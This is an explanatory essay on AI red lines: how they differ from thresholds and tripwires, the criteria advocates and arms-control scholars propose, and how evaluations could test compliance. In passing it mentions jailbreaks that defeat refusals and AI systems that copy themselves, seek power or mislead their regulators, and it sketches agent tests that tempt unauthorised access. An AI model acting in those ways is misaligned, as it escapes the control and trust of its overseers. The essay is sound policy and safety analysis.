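# What makes a good AI red line: clarity, verifiability, universality and timing

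## What an AI red line is and what it is for

An AI red line is a prohibition without exceptions on some use, behaviour or capability of artificial intelligence, with a response to violations fixed in advance. Candidates include bans on letting an AI system decide whether to launch nuclear weapons and on building one that can copy itself without human permission. A few are already law in some places. The European Union, for example, bans social scoring with AI. Most are still proposals. Their advocates want to prevent harms so large or so hard to reverse that punishing someone afterwards would do little good.

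The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign addressed to governments, defines red lines as specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A post on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, gives nearly the same definition and adds the word "non-negotiable". The words "specific" and "non-negotiable" distinguish a red line from three things that people often confuse with it.

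A red line is more specific than a general principle. If a government declares that AI should respect human rights, a developer learns what to care about, but an inspector still can't tell which systems are in breach. This distinction is not always observed. The OECD-hosted post lists among existing red lines a G7 request that organisations not develop or deploy AI systems that undermine democratic values, which is worded as a ban but is as imprecise as a principle.

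A threshold is a stated level of some measured quantity at which a duty begins. One example comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. A company may pass such a level as long as it registers.

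A tripwire is closer to a red line. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, uses the term for a capability that would pose serious catastrophic risks and so require strong, possibly costly safeguards. It is the "if" half of an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development until they are. The developer may proceed once the safeguards work, whereas a red line would still forbid it. The same capability can therefore be a tripwire in one document and a red line in another, depending on what each document allows after the capability is reached.

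### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

Red lines also differ in what they forbid. A use line prohibits people from doing certain things with AI. The standard example is a ban on mass surveillance, which applies to the police force or ministry that would run the system, not to the software's ability to carry it out.

A behaviour line prohibits an AI system from doing something, no matter who asks for it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a council on the future of AI, lists breaking into computer systems as a candidate. An AI agent that hacks a server to finish an errand for its user crosses that line, even if the user wanted nothing illegal.

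A capability line prohibits AI systems from having a particular ability. Karnofsky's leading example of a dangerous capability, which he treats as a tripwire, is the ability to walk a novice through constructing a weapon of mass destruction. If it were a red line instead, nobody would be allowed to build a model with this ability, even one that refuses every request for a weapon.

Advocates often treat capabilities and behaviours as one kind. The Global Call's organisers define "behaviors" as what AI systems *can* do, and they list systems capable of self-replication under that heading. The Future Society is one of the two organisations that run the campaign, and its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) does name all three kinds, which are applications, capabilities and behaviours.

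It is worth separating capability from behaviour because a model can have a capability for years without showing the behaviour. Usually the behaviour is prevented by training the model to refuse, and that training has been fragile. Karnofsky wrote in December 2024 that users could "jailbreak" commercial models, using certain patterns of dialogue to get them to break their rules and cooperate with nearly any task. Anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) may also be able to remove the refusals. A capability line does not depend on refusals working, but it is more restrictive because it also rules out models whose knowledge has good uses.

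Enforcement also differs by type of line. According to the World Economic Forum article, use lines would work like most law on human conduct, with penalties after the fact, while behaviour lines may also need design requirements before a system goes on the market. Even that could be too late for a capability line, because the developer crosses it in training, before there is a product to inspect.

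### From diplomacy to AI

The phrase "red line" came to AI from foreign policy. Ben Zimmer, a language columnist, said in VOA's *Decoding Netanyahu's 'Red Line' Against Iran* (2012) that the earliest example he had seen of the Hebrew equivalent was from 1975, when the Israeli foreign minister Yigal Allon spoke of a red line that Washington had drawn for the Arab countries. A year later, Israel gave Syria its conditions for a Syrian intervention in Lebanon through Washington. According to *The United States, Israel and the 1976 Red Lines in Lebanon* (2021), a study of American and Israeli archives, Israel proved flexible on several of those conditions, but Syria clearly understood that it must not cross one boundary marked on a map of southern Lebanon. This may be because a line on a map makes it clear whether an army has crossed it.

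In 2012 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu drew a red line on a cartoon bomb at the United Nations to mark a limit on Iran's nuclear programme, and President Obama threatened a response if Syria's government used chemical weapons. *Crossing the Red Line*, by Robinson, Diehl and Pack, classes such statements as coercive diplomacy, in which one state specifies an action and threatens to punish another for taking it.

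The idea reached AI in a prominent form at the second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. According to the hosts' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), those present included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. They agreed on five lines, which they described as a non-exhaustive list:

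- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No AI system should be able to make copies of itself, or make itself better, unless humans explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability counts as well.
- **Power seeking.** No AI system should take actions to increase its power and influence unduly.
- **Assisting weapon development.** No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
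- **Cyberattacks.** No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No AI system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

Three of the five lines concern what a system is "able" to do, so they are capability lines. The one on power seeking is a behaviour line, and the one on weapons could be read either way. The deception line differs from the others because its purpose is to protect the checks on them. The scientists also outlined enforcement. Countries would open their markets only to countries whose domestic rules pass an international audit, and developers would have to show that their systems will not cross the lines. Much was left undefined, and a year later *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous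 AI Development* (2025) pointed out that the criteria for meaningful human approval, which the first line depends on, were still unclear.

In May 2024 sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how it chose them. If no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. That last promise has the force of a red line, but it applies only when mitigation is not enough, and each company sets its own thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and the signatories may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. The UK government's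 *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed at the same summit to work on shared thresholds.

The signatories also promised to publish company policies, now called frontier safety frameworks, that tie capability thresholds to safeguards. Three companies had one by then or soon after, and the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes those early versions. OpenAI's framework graded models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. It barred the company from selling a model still rated "high" after safeguards, and from further developing one still rated "critical". Anthropic tied rising capabilities to stricter "AI safety levels". Google DeepMind defined "critical capability levels" but decided case by case which safeguards each would need.

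All of this depends on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. The cheap ones are quizzes. If a model answers biology questions worse than a person without access to such a model, it is unlikely to give good advice on bioweapons. A more expensive evaluation would give novices in a laboratory a harmless task as hard as the dangerous one, and compare how they do with and without the model. As of 2024, most evaluations were of the cheap kind. Results from either kind can mislead, because a model that fails may do better with different prompting or more tools, and one that passes may have memorised similar tasks.

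The Global Call, run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, followed on 22 September 2025, during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. It launched with more than 200 prominent signatories and over 50 organisations, and the campaign's page has since listed more than 300 signatories and more than 90 organisations. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer, Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 that is "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" and holds every provider of advanced AI to the same limits.

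The call itself names no red lines. Its organisers offer ten examples in their answers to common questions, six on uses and four on behaviours, but stress that they endorse none of them. They do think a treaty needs a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance that outsiders can audit, and an independent body to oversee it.

### Four jobs for one line

Advocates want red lines to serve several purposes, often at once, and a line that serves one well may serve another poorly.

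The oldest purpose of a red line is to deter. Someone threatens a consequence, and the line marks where it begins. Most importantly, everyone must be able to recognise a crossing, and the threat must be believable. Anne Holper, a conflict researcher interviewed in DW's *Political 'red lines'* (2024), calls red lines a paradoxical instrument: the party that drew the line would rather not impose the punishment, but failing to do so may damage its credibility and power more than the transgression itself would have. Vague wording makes it easier to deny that a line was crossed. When President Biden called an Israeli ground offensive in Rafah a red line and Israeli forces then moved in, the White House said they had not crossed it because this was not a "major ground operation". An AI company with an ambiguous line and a finished product could make the same kind of denial.

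Robinson and colleagues distinguish threats that preserve the status quo from threats that demand a change to it, and the second kind usually carries a deadline. AI red lines may need to be of both kinds. A ban on a capability that no system has yet doesn't require anyone to change what they are doing. But the World Economic Forum authors link some of the behaviours on their list to violations that have already happened or that tests have shown to be feasible, and banning those behaviours requires somebody to stop.

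Red lines can also help rivals coordinate. The Beijing scientists described theirs as an "international coordination mechanism", and the Global Call's organisers present such lines as the lowest common denominator on which even hostile states can agree. The aim is to prevent a race in which each company or country cuts corners because it expects the others to. A shared line helps only if it binds all of them and each can check on the rest, so universality and verifiability matter most for this purpose. Punishment matters less if every party prefers mutual restraint to a race, but it is far from certain that they all do.

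Some advocates care most about forcing developers to build safeguards. The World Economic Forum piece calls for lines that demand far more than a simple filter on a model's output, because lines that are easy to comply with would not advance safety engineering. The OECD-hosted post, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, makes a comparison with nuclear power, where an operator must prove an extraordinarily low chance of failure before switching on a plant, whether or not it yet knows how to design one that safe. According to the post, developers of current language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within a given line. That is a serious objection for anyone who wants deterrence or a quick treaty, but for those who want better engineering it is the reason to draw the line. For this purpose, the criterion that matters is that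 the line be defined precisely enough for developers to prove that their systems will stay within it.

The remaining purpose of a red line is to give warning, which depends most on where the line is drawn. For AI, the Carnegie Endowment describes leaving a buffer, so that safeguards are due when evaluations suggest a dangerous capability is near rather than when it is plainly present. Nuclear diplomats have long faced the same choice. Robinson and colleagues explain that states tend to draw their lines early, at the production of significant quantities of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and accept that a country which crosses may not be seeking a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty permits most activity at that stage, so it is awkward to condemn the crossing as an outrage. Crossing a line at the manufacture of plutonium metal would be much harder to explain away as civilian, but a line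 drawn that late may do little to keep the country from being able to build a weapon.

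## The criteria that advocates, policy analysts and arms-control scholars propose

AI safety advocates, policy analysts and arms-control scholars have all written lists of what a prohibition needs in order to work. The advocates and analysts based their lists on reasoning about AI systems that mostly did not exist yet. The arms-control scholars studied why some past bans on weapons, from medieval crossbows to cluster munitions, lasted and others failed.

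### What advocates ask for

In their World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors name three properties that the most effective and enforceable red lines would have. "Clarity" means the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. "Obvious unacceptability" means a violation would do severe harm and clearly conflict with what society tolerates. "Universality" means the line applies consistently across contexts, places and times.

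Obvious unacceptability requires both the potential for severe harm and a breach of a settled norm, which don't always go together. Karnofsky includes the ability to automate AI research among his tripwires because he thinks it could lead to a catastrophe, but many people would call it progress, so it breaks no settled norm. Most people object to an AI system that pretends to be human, and Russell and his co-authors list it as a candidate red line, but a single instance seldom does severe harm. If a line meets both conditions, nobody has to argue about whether the benefits outweigh the harms when someone crosses it. But the criterion also excludes some grave dangers because they don't look outrageous.

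Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, suggest starting from fundamental rights when deciding what counts as unacceptable. They cite a UN resolution that calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law. This approach gives negotiators existing law to argue from. It is more useful for uses such as social scoring than for an AI system that copies itself, because copying alone may not violate anyone's rights.

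The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* instead point to agreement among experts and diplomats. They report that the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop they held: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; offensive hacking; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and the safety of children. This is some evidence of a shared view, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably already agree on a lot, and they could all condemn mass manipulation while defining it differently.

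Russell and his co-authors test their nine examples against their own criteria and find that several fall short. A ban on AI systems advising people on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries, and the groups that discrimination law protects also vary by country. Their proposed ban on physical attacks on humans may have a similar problem, though they don't mention it, because a possible exception for regulated military systems means it would not apply in every context.

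They also want compliance to be difficult, which is separate from the three properties. Developers would need system-wide monitoring, rigorous testing and enforceable accountability to comply. Russell and his co-authors complain that developers now build a system first and try to reduce its harmful tendencies afterwards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the post on the OECD's site, argues more bluntly that the required level of safety should depend mainly on what humanity needs to protect itself, not on what developers can do.

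The Global Call itself has a shorter list. It asks for red lines that are "clear and verifiable" and that bind all providers of advanced AI. Verifiable is a stronger condition than measurable, because a company can measure its own model in private, whereas verification requires that somebody outside the company can find out whether it complied.

### Karnofsky's five desiderata

Karnofsky wrote his list for tripwires, to identify the capabilities that deserve expensive preparation, which may not be the ones that deserve a permanent ban. His first criterion is a plausible threat model in which an AI with the capability would add to the risks society already faces if developers released it widely and without special safeguards.

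Karnofsky also reserves if-then commitments for safeguards that are very costly or take a long time to prepare. If quick and cheap measures would cut the risk to a low level, he sees no need for a commitment, because developers can adopt those measures as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. His examples of difficult safeguards are making a model refuse harmful requests reliably, protecting its weights against determined thieves who may have help from insiders, and having a strong plan to detect or counter a model that seeks power against its developers' intentions.

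His next criterion is very high potential damage. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. He doesn't define either likelihood numerically. If "nontrivial" meant 1 per cent and "substantial" meant 10 per cent, both tests would imply an expected loss of at least $1 billion.

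The figures are based on the principle that safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including the cost of delaying beneficial uses of AI. Suppose a safeguard lowers the chance of a catastrophe from *p* to *q*, and the catastrophe would cost *D*. The safeguard is worth having if (*p* − *q*) × *D* is greater than its total cost. Halving a 1 per cent chance of a $100 billion catastrophe would justify a total cost of up to $500 million.

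This criterion excludes a lot, because Karnofsky wants the damage to be high even after society has had a chance to respond. A model that is very useful for fraud might not qualify, because after the first incidents banks could invest in better detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and prevent most of the losses. He admits that such forecasts depend heavily on judgement. When he wrote, nobody had published an in-depth threat model for any of the capabilities on his list.

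A tripwire's description should also help people design what he calls a limit eval, the hardest test of the capability that they could in principle run and use for decisions.

Finally, the capability should be one that might emerge relatively soon. Karnofsky therefore mostly keeps to abilities that at least some humans have, and imagines an AI system that acts through a computer, as a remote worker would. He also drops some capabilities when another on the list would be a good proxy or early warning for them. Of the six tripwires that remain, two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern hacking, one concerns much cheaper mass persuasion, and one concerns the automation of AI research.

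### What the history of weapons bans suggests

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, divide the causes of successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on a weapon's military value compared with how horrible it seems, whether for wounding cruelly, killing indiscriminately or threatening the political order. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones, but states that have them refuse to give them up because they are so effective. Feasibility depends on whether states are clear about the restraint they want, can comply with it and can verify that others comply, and on how many states need to take part.

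They built their account on two earlier ones. Sean Watts identified six features of a weapon that affect whether states regulate it. States resist regulating weapons that are effective, that their forces already use widely, or that cause wounds military hospitals can treat. Notorious weapons are easier to regulate. The record for novel weapons is mixed. Powerful states often try to restrain weapons that would disrupt the existing order, but they rarely succeed.

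Rebecca Crootof looked only at bans and identified eight factors. A ban is more likely if the weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is inherently indiscriminate. It is less likely if the weapon has proven useful or is the only means of achieving some goal. The remaining factors are a narrow and clear definition, an existing treaty to build on, pressure from campaigners and the public, and support from enough countries, including the most important ones.

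Watts and Crootof agree that a weapon's effectiveness is arguably the most important factor in whether a ban succeeds. The medieval Church banned the use of crossbows against Christians in fairly plain wording, and Europe's ruling class detested the weapon. But crossbows were so effective that they were in widespread use a few decades after Pope Innocent II restated the ban in 1139.

This historical evidence is better than anything behind the AI lists because it concerns bans that held or failed. But the theory Scharre and Lamberth draw from it may be too easy to fit to the cases afterwards. They conclude that simple, complete bans do better than complicated rules. Yet the complicated treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union worked at least for a time, and they point out that only two parties had to agree. The land mine ban also succeeded despite its complicated exceptions,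 which they explain by noting that its drafters put the exceptions in the definitions and kept the headline prohibition absolute. Both explanations are plausible, but with this many factors and a limited number of cases, the theory could account for almost any outcome.

Scholars of deterrence also consider how adversaries try to get around a red line. Dan Altman's *Advancing without Attacking* (2018) presents crises as a game in which states try to make gains by outmanoeuvring each other's red lines, exploiting the other side's reluctance to use force first. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* makes the same argument, drawing on the Berlin blockade, the Cuban missile crisis and land grabs since 1918. In this account, states look for grey areas and other weaknesses in a red line and take as much as they can without crossing it.

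If that is right, a red line also needs to be complete, meaning it covers every practical route to what it is supposed to prevent. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of the 1899 Hague delegates, who restricted projectiles filled with gas but did not ban gas in canisters. Germany exploited the loophole early in the First World War. The Beijing scientists may have had a similar gap in mind when they counted creating a new system of equal ability as self-replication, since an AI system could otherwise obey a ban on copying itself and still train an equally capable successor.

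Careful wording has limits. South Asian Voices' *Advancing without Attacking in India-Pakistan Conflict Dynamics* criticises Altman's theory because neither India nor Pakistan shies away from using force when the opportunity arises. Closing a loophole constrains only those who would rather not cross the line openly. Lebovic (2016) argues in *Red Lines and Green Lights* that the United States and its allies prefer tangible indicators when they judge suspect nuclear programmes, and that Cold War debates over nuclear policy showed the same preference and neglected what the Soviets were trying to achieve. The same could happen with AI if people choose red lines because the quantity involved is easy to measure.

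### Comparing the lists

The table combines the main lists. A dash means the criterion is not on that author's list, although the author may discuss it elsewhere.

| Criterion | World Economic Forum | *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Karnofsky | Scharre and Lamberth | Crootof | Watts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Well defined and measurable | Clear | Precise enough to guide a limit eval | Clarity about the restraint wanted | Narrow and clear | – |
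| Outside verification | – | Verifiable | – | States can verify compliance | – | – |
| Severity | Severe harm, obviously unacceptable | Universally unacceptable risk | Catastrophe above $10 billion or $100 billion | Perceived horribleness | Unnecessary suffering, indiscriminate harm | Wounds medicine cannot treat |
| Plausible threat model | – | – | Required | – | – | – |
| Who is covered | Everyone, everywhere | All advanced AI providers | – | Easier if few states are needed | Enough states, including key ones | – |
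| Value of what parties give up | – | – | Lost benefits count as a cost | Low military value helps | Low or replaceable utility helps | Low effectiveness and limited deployment help |
| Difficulty of complying | Should be high | – | Should be high | Must be manageable | – | – |
| Precedent | – | – | – | Earlier agreements help | An existing treaty helps | – |
| Public pressure | – | – | – | – | Campaigns may help | Notoriety helps |
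| Timing | Same rule at all times | Agreement by end of 2026 | Capability may come soon | Value and horror change over time | – | Mixed record for new weapons |

Clarity and severity are the most widely shared criteria. Only Watts, who classifies weapons rather than the wording of agreements, leaves out clarity. But writers differ on what counts as severe. Randolph and Rotenberg approve of the 1988 American ban on lawn darts, which came after the game had caused just a few deaths. The ban may have been good product regulation, but a few deaths are far below Karnofsky's threshold.

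A candidate red line can also do well on severity but badly on clarity. Help with weapons of mass destruction is the first danger on Karnofsky's list of tripwires, but it is also among the examples that Russell and his co-authors find hard to define. An author who put clarity first might leave it out, even though it is one of the worst risks.

The lists conflict more directly over who must be covered. Russell and his co-authors consider a line better if it applies everywhere. Scharre and Lamberth find that every additional country whose cooperation is necessary makes an agreement harder to reach. They would still want the countries that matter most to join. They are less optimistic because AI is spreading widely, so many actors would have to comply.

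Most of these differences come from what each author wants the line to do. Russell and his co-authors want better safety engineering, so they care about whether a developer could show that a system complies, even if showing it is difficult. They also say their lines need not cover every undesirable behaviour. Karnofsky has to choose which dangers justify costly preparation, so he needs a threat model and damage figures, and he keeps his list short. Arms-control scholars study rivals with no authority above them, so they ask what each side gives up and whether each can check on the other. Completeness matters most to someone whose adversary is looking for a gap.

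The most serious omission from the AI lists is what a state would lose by accepting the line. Karnofsky counts lost benefits, but only for society as a whole. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty will also ask whether its rivals would gain an advantage. Historically, that concern has probably done more than any other to defeat weapons bans.

### What the lists say about timing

Most of the lists include timing, but its meaning varies. Russell and his co-authors ask for consistency across times, meaning that the rule should not change. The Global Call's organisers want governments to agree by a certain date, because they think waiting would leave less technical and political room for effective action. Karnofsky asks when a capability might arrive.

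Scharre and Lamberth ask how mature a technology should be before states ban it. An early ban is easier in one respect, since armed forces don't yet depend on the weapon and nobody inside them is lobbying to keep it. But states may refuse to give up a weapon whose value they don't know, and they may not appreciate how terrible it is until someone uses it, as happened with poison gas and nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth also doubt that negotiators can predict technical details, so they recommend that early bans focus on what a weapon is intended to do, as the ban on lasers intended to blind people permanently does.

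None of the proposed criteria for AI red lines covers how far before the harm a negotiator should draw the line. Karnofsky comes closest when he uses one capability as an early warning for others, but he does not say how much warning is enough. Writers on nuclear red lines have addressed the problem more directly. Hymans and Gratias compare President Obama's line, no Iranian nuclear weapon, with Netanyahu's earlier one, no Iranian nuclear weapons capability. They argue that Netanyahu's position implicitly treats a certain quantity of highly enriched uranium as essentially equivalent to a bomb. So the dispute over where to draw the line was partly about how much work Iran would still have to do after it had the material.

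### Hard to comply with, or cheap to accept?

Russell and his co-authors want red lines that are hard to comply with, but in arms control, limits that are easy to comply with seem to have worked better. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked remarkably well, and Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to how little armies give up by complying. They may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind people temporarily, which have a similar effect on the battlefield. By contrast, early twentieth-century limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing were difficult to follow in practice, and states abandoned them during war.

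Part of the conflict disappears if we separate the value of what a red line forbids from the work of making sure that a system never does it. For the laser ban, both are low. A ban on AI systems copying themselves without permission probably also forbids little of value, since few customers want a product that does this, but proving that a capable system never will is very hard. Such a red line could satisfy Russell while requiring governments to give up little that they want.

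A red line against self-replicating AI would be hard for governments to enforce, even though nobody wants such systems, because demanding proof of compliance would at present also hold back the race to build better AI. According to the OECD-hosted post, developers of current language models probably cannot give that proof, so insisting on it would halt most of the industry, including systems that armed forces may want. Scharre and Lamberth warn that militaries see AI as "game-changing" and may be reluctant to put some applications off limits.

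Advocates can answer with the comparison to nuclear power. It is a good argument for national law, where a regulator can keep a plant shut even if the operator objects, but a weaker one for a treaty, because no regulator has that power over states.

States can still show mutual restraint when it means giving up an advantage. Most have refrained from using chemical weapons, even though these have military value, if only because they force the enemy to fight in gas masks. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this to the suffering the weapons cause and to fear of retaliation in kind. It is unclear whether AI red lines could rely on the same fear. A state that uses gas risks having it used on its own soldiers, whereas a state deciding whether to skip a burdensome safety proof may already assume that its rivals are skipping theirs, and so have no such response to fear.

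## How a prohibition is made clear enough to test

Nearly every list of criteria for red lines includes clarity, but most don't explain how to write a clear one. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's site, describes a method. Policymakers, regulators and experts first set two boundaries for a behaviour, one around the cases that are definitely acceptable and one around those that are definitely unacceptable. They narrow the grey area between them by working through specific cases until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. Developers must then prove that their systems stay within the line or redesign them.

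Once a ban's boundaries define what counts as a violation, an inspector still needs a way to measure whether a system commits violations, or could, and a threshold for acting on the result. Two bans on the World Economic Forum's list, on weapons advice and on breaking into computers, show how much work it takes to develop the measurement and set the threshold.

### Advice on weapons

The World Economic Forum wording prohibits AI systems from facilitating the development of weapons of mass destruction by malicious actors. "Facilitate" could cover a chemistry lesson, and an AI system usually can't tell who is malicious. The OECD-hosted post has a narrower rule for biological weapons: a system must never give an unauthorised user "detailed, actionable assistance" associated with real bioweapons processes. This version depends on whether the user is authorised, which somebody could check, rather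 than on the user's intent.

Explaining how vaccines work is clearly allowed, and walking someone through growing and releasing a dangerous pathogen is clearly prohibited. A question about why a bacterial culture keeps dying is harder to classify, because a vaccine technician and a terrorist might ask it in the same words. The value of the answer also depends on what the person already knows. A trained microbiologist may need only one hint about a failed step, while a complete protocol could be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. An inspector therefore can't tell from the answer alone how much it helped.

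Karnofsky avoids this problem by specifying the user in advance. His tripwire for basic chemical and biological weapons assumes someone with a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no deep expertise. A model crosses it if it can advise this person as effectively as a human expert could, giving them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a plausibly catastrophic weapon. A separate tripwire covers state weapons programmes with moderate resources. A model crosses that one if it could bring several such programmes up to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts as of 2023. The prohibition is split into two tests because a model could help novices a great deal while adding little for professionals.

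Tying the comparison to 2023 keeps the baseline fixed. Karnofsky, who discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, quotes an early Google definition under which a model is dangerous if it significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats "compared to other means". If those other means include AI models already on sale, each new model could be only slightly more helpful than the last, and the industry could pass the danger point without any single model crossing the line. Anthropic's early wording was better in this respect because it gave search engines and textbooks as examples of the baseline.

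Karnofsky thinks vague definitions were workable while models were weak, because a model that failed easy tests was far from the danger under almost any reading. He expects vague definitions to cause trouble as models improve and people have to design harder tests.

For the measurement, his ideal experiment would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise and tell them to make a particular weapon. They would have basic equipment, public sources and the AI model, but no human adviser. A control group would have everything except the model. Karnofsky asks whether the first group would succeed reasonably often and whether it would do better than the control group. If *p*₁ is the share who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it, the model crosses the line when

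*p*₁ ≥ *a* and *p*₁ − *p*₀ ≥ *b*,

where *a* and *b* are numbers that somebody has to choose. Without the condition on *b*, a model could fail the test merely because the task was easy. The condition on *a* has a cost. A model that raised the success rate from 1 to 3 per cent would probably not meet it, although that increase could matter a great deal if thousands of people tried. Choosing *a* and *b* means deciding how much danger to accept, and the experiment can't make that decision.

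Chance complicates the result too. Suppose five of 20 people succeed with the model and two of 20 succeed without it. Even if the model made no difference, luck would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in five. A regulator who treats such a result as a crossing will sometimes stop a harmless model, but waiting for stronger evidence will sometimes mean clearing a dangerous one. The economist Thomas Schelling describes the same problem in air defence in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and on a fixed budget, reducing one error generally increases the other. Spending more can reduce both. In a weapons study, that would mean recruiting more people.

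If a red line concerns behaviour, such as whether a model refuses to help, the test should have skilled people try to defeat the refusals, and the pass mark should state how much effort the refusals must withstand. An average success rate is the wrong measure because, as the OECD-hosted post points out, people find jailbreaks through intensive, directed search, not by random error. A model might refuse 999 out of 1,000 harmful requests, but an attacker who finds the wording that works can reuse it and share it.

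### Breaking into computers

Whether an action violates the ban on breaking into computer systems depends on whether the owner gave permission. The World Economic Forum article describes the offence as "unauthorized system access". A security tester hired by the owner routinely runs the same commands that would be a break-in on a stranger's server, so an inspector looking only at the network traffic could not tell the two apart.

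An agent is clearly within bounds if it probes machines listed in a contract with their owner, and clearly out of bounds if it uses a stolen password to enter the server of a company that has agreed to nothing. Other cases are less clear. A user may falsely claim to own a server, or a contract may cover a company's website but not the cloud provider that hosts it. A regulator could settle many of these cases by forbidding an agent to enter any machine that is not on a list approved by the owners. The agent could then no longer help people who are locked out of their own router and can't prove it is theirs, but compliance would be easy to measure. An inspector could count the agent's entries into unlisted machines and require zero to pass. One possible test would place the agent in a simulated network and give it a task that is easier to finish by entering a forbidden machine.

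Permission is easier to test than intent because an owner can put it in writing beforehand. Written permission also helps inspectors test a capability line, which depends on whether a model *could* support serious attacks. Karnofsky suggests giving a model to experts as skilled as the staff of a moderately resourced state cyber programme. They would attempt attacks as difficult as those that top programmes have carried out, but against partners who had agreed to be targets. They would disclose how they got in and leave sensitive data alone.

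A ban on power-seeking remains vague even after this kind of work. The OECD-hosted post suggests prohibiting actions that give an AI system a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which might cover an agent that rents more computing power to finish a user's job. It also suggests listing special cases to clarify the definition, but someone would have to extend the list whenever agents took on a new kind of task.

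### From the hardest test to a cheaper one

The exercise with consenting partners is one of Karnofsky's limit evals, the hardest tests that people could in principle run within a year or so. His ideal weapons experiment doesn't qualify, because participants would have to make and release a weapon. The limit eval is the nearest safe version, in which they attempt the hardest stages of the work with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that can't spread between people.

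Karnofsky cites the Nth Country Experiment as a precedent. To assess the risk of nuclear proliferation, the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory challenged physicists who had just received their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon with basic support and no access to classified information. The laboratory watched them attempt the task instead of asking experts how hard it was.

A model that does well on a limit eval might still be unable to cause a catastrophe, since real attackers don't work under controlled conditions. But no harder practical test remains that could show it to be safe. Karnofsky concludes that the developer should then act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability. This rule prevents a developer from responding to every bad result by asking for a more realistic test.

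Limit evals are expensive and slow, so most of the testing has to use something cheaper. Karnofsky's method is to test for prerequisites, which are simpler tasks that a model would have to be able to do to pass the limit eval. If a model fails one, that is evidence that it would also fail the limit eval. For the weapons test, a prerequisite might be a written question about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, because a model that can't diagnose the problem on paper is unlikely to guide a beginner through the procedure. The tester learns much less from a correct answer, because many models that can do the simpler task can't pass the limit eval. The tester then moves to a harder prerequisite and eventually to the limit eval itself.

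The weak point is the claim that *T* is a prerequisite, because a model might help a novice in some way the test's designers never considered. A model's failure on the test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. Karnofsky says an evaluation should estimate how close a model can come to the dangerous capability when someone uses the model effectively.

Choosing a capability because it is easy to measure can also narrow the prohibition. Karnofsky picked his persuasion tripwire partly because it suits concrete evaluation. An expert would use AI to try to change votes more cheaply than advertising or canvassing can, and an experiment with volunteers would measure the result. That is much clearer than a ban on "material" manipulation. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports a meeting where experts disagreed about what "material" means.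 But those experts also worried about chatbots that make users emotionally dependent, which a test of cost per vote would not detect.

### Rules and standards

The long-standing legal distinction between rules and standards explains what regulators gain and lose when they turn a vague ban into a test. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, because a driver knows its content before setting out. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was reasonable only after the driver has acted. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, argues that rules typically cost more to create, because the lawmaker has to work out the details in advance, while standards tend to cost more to use, because each person has to predict how a court would judge their conduct and the court then has to judge it.

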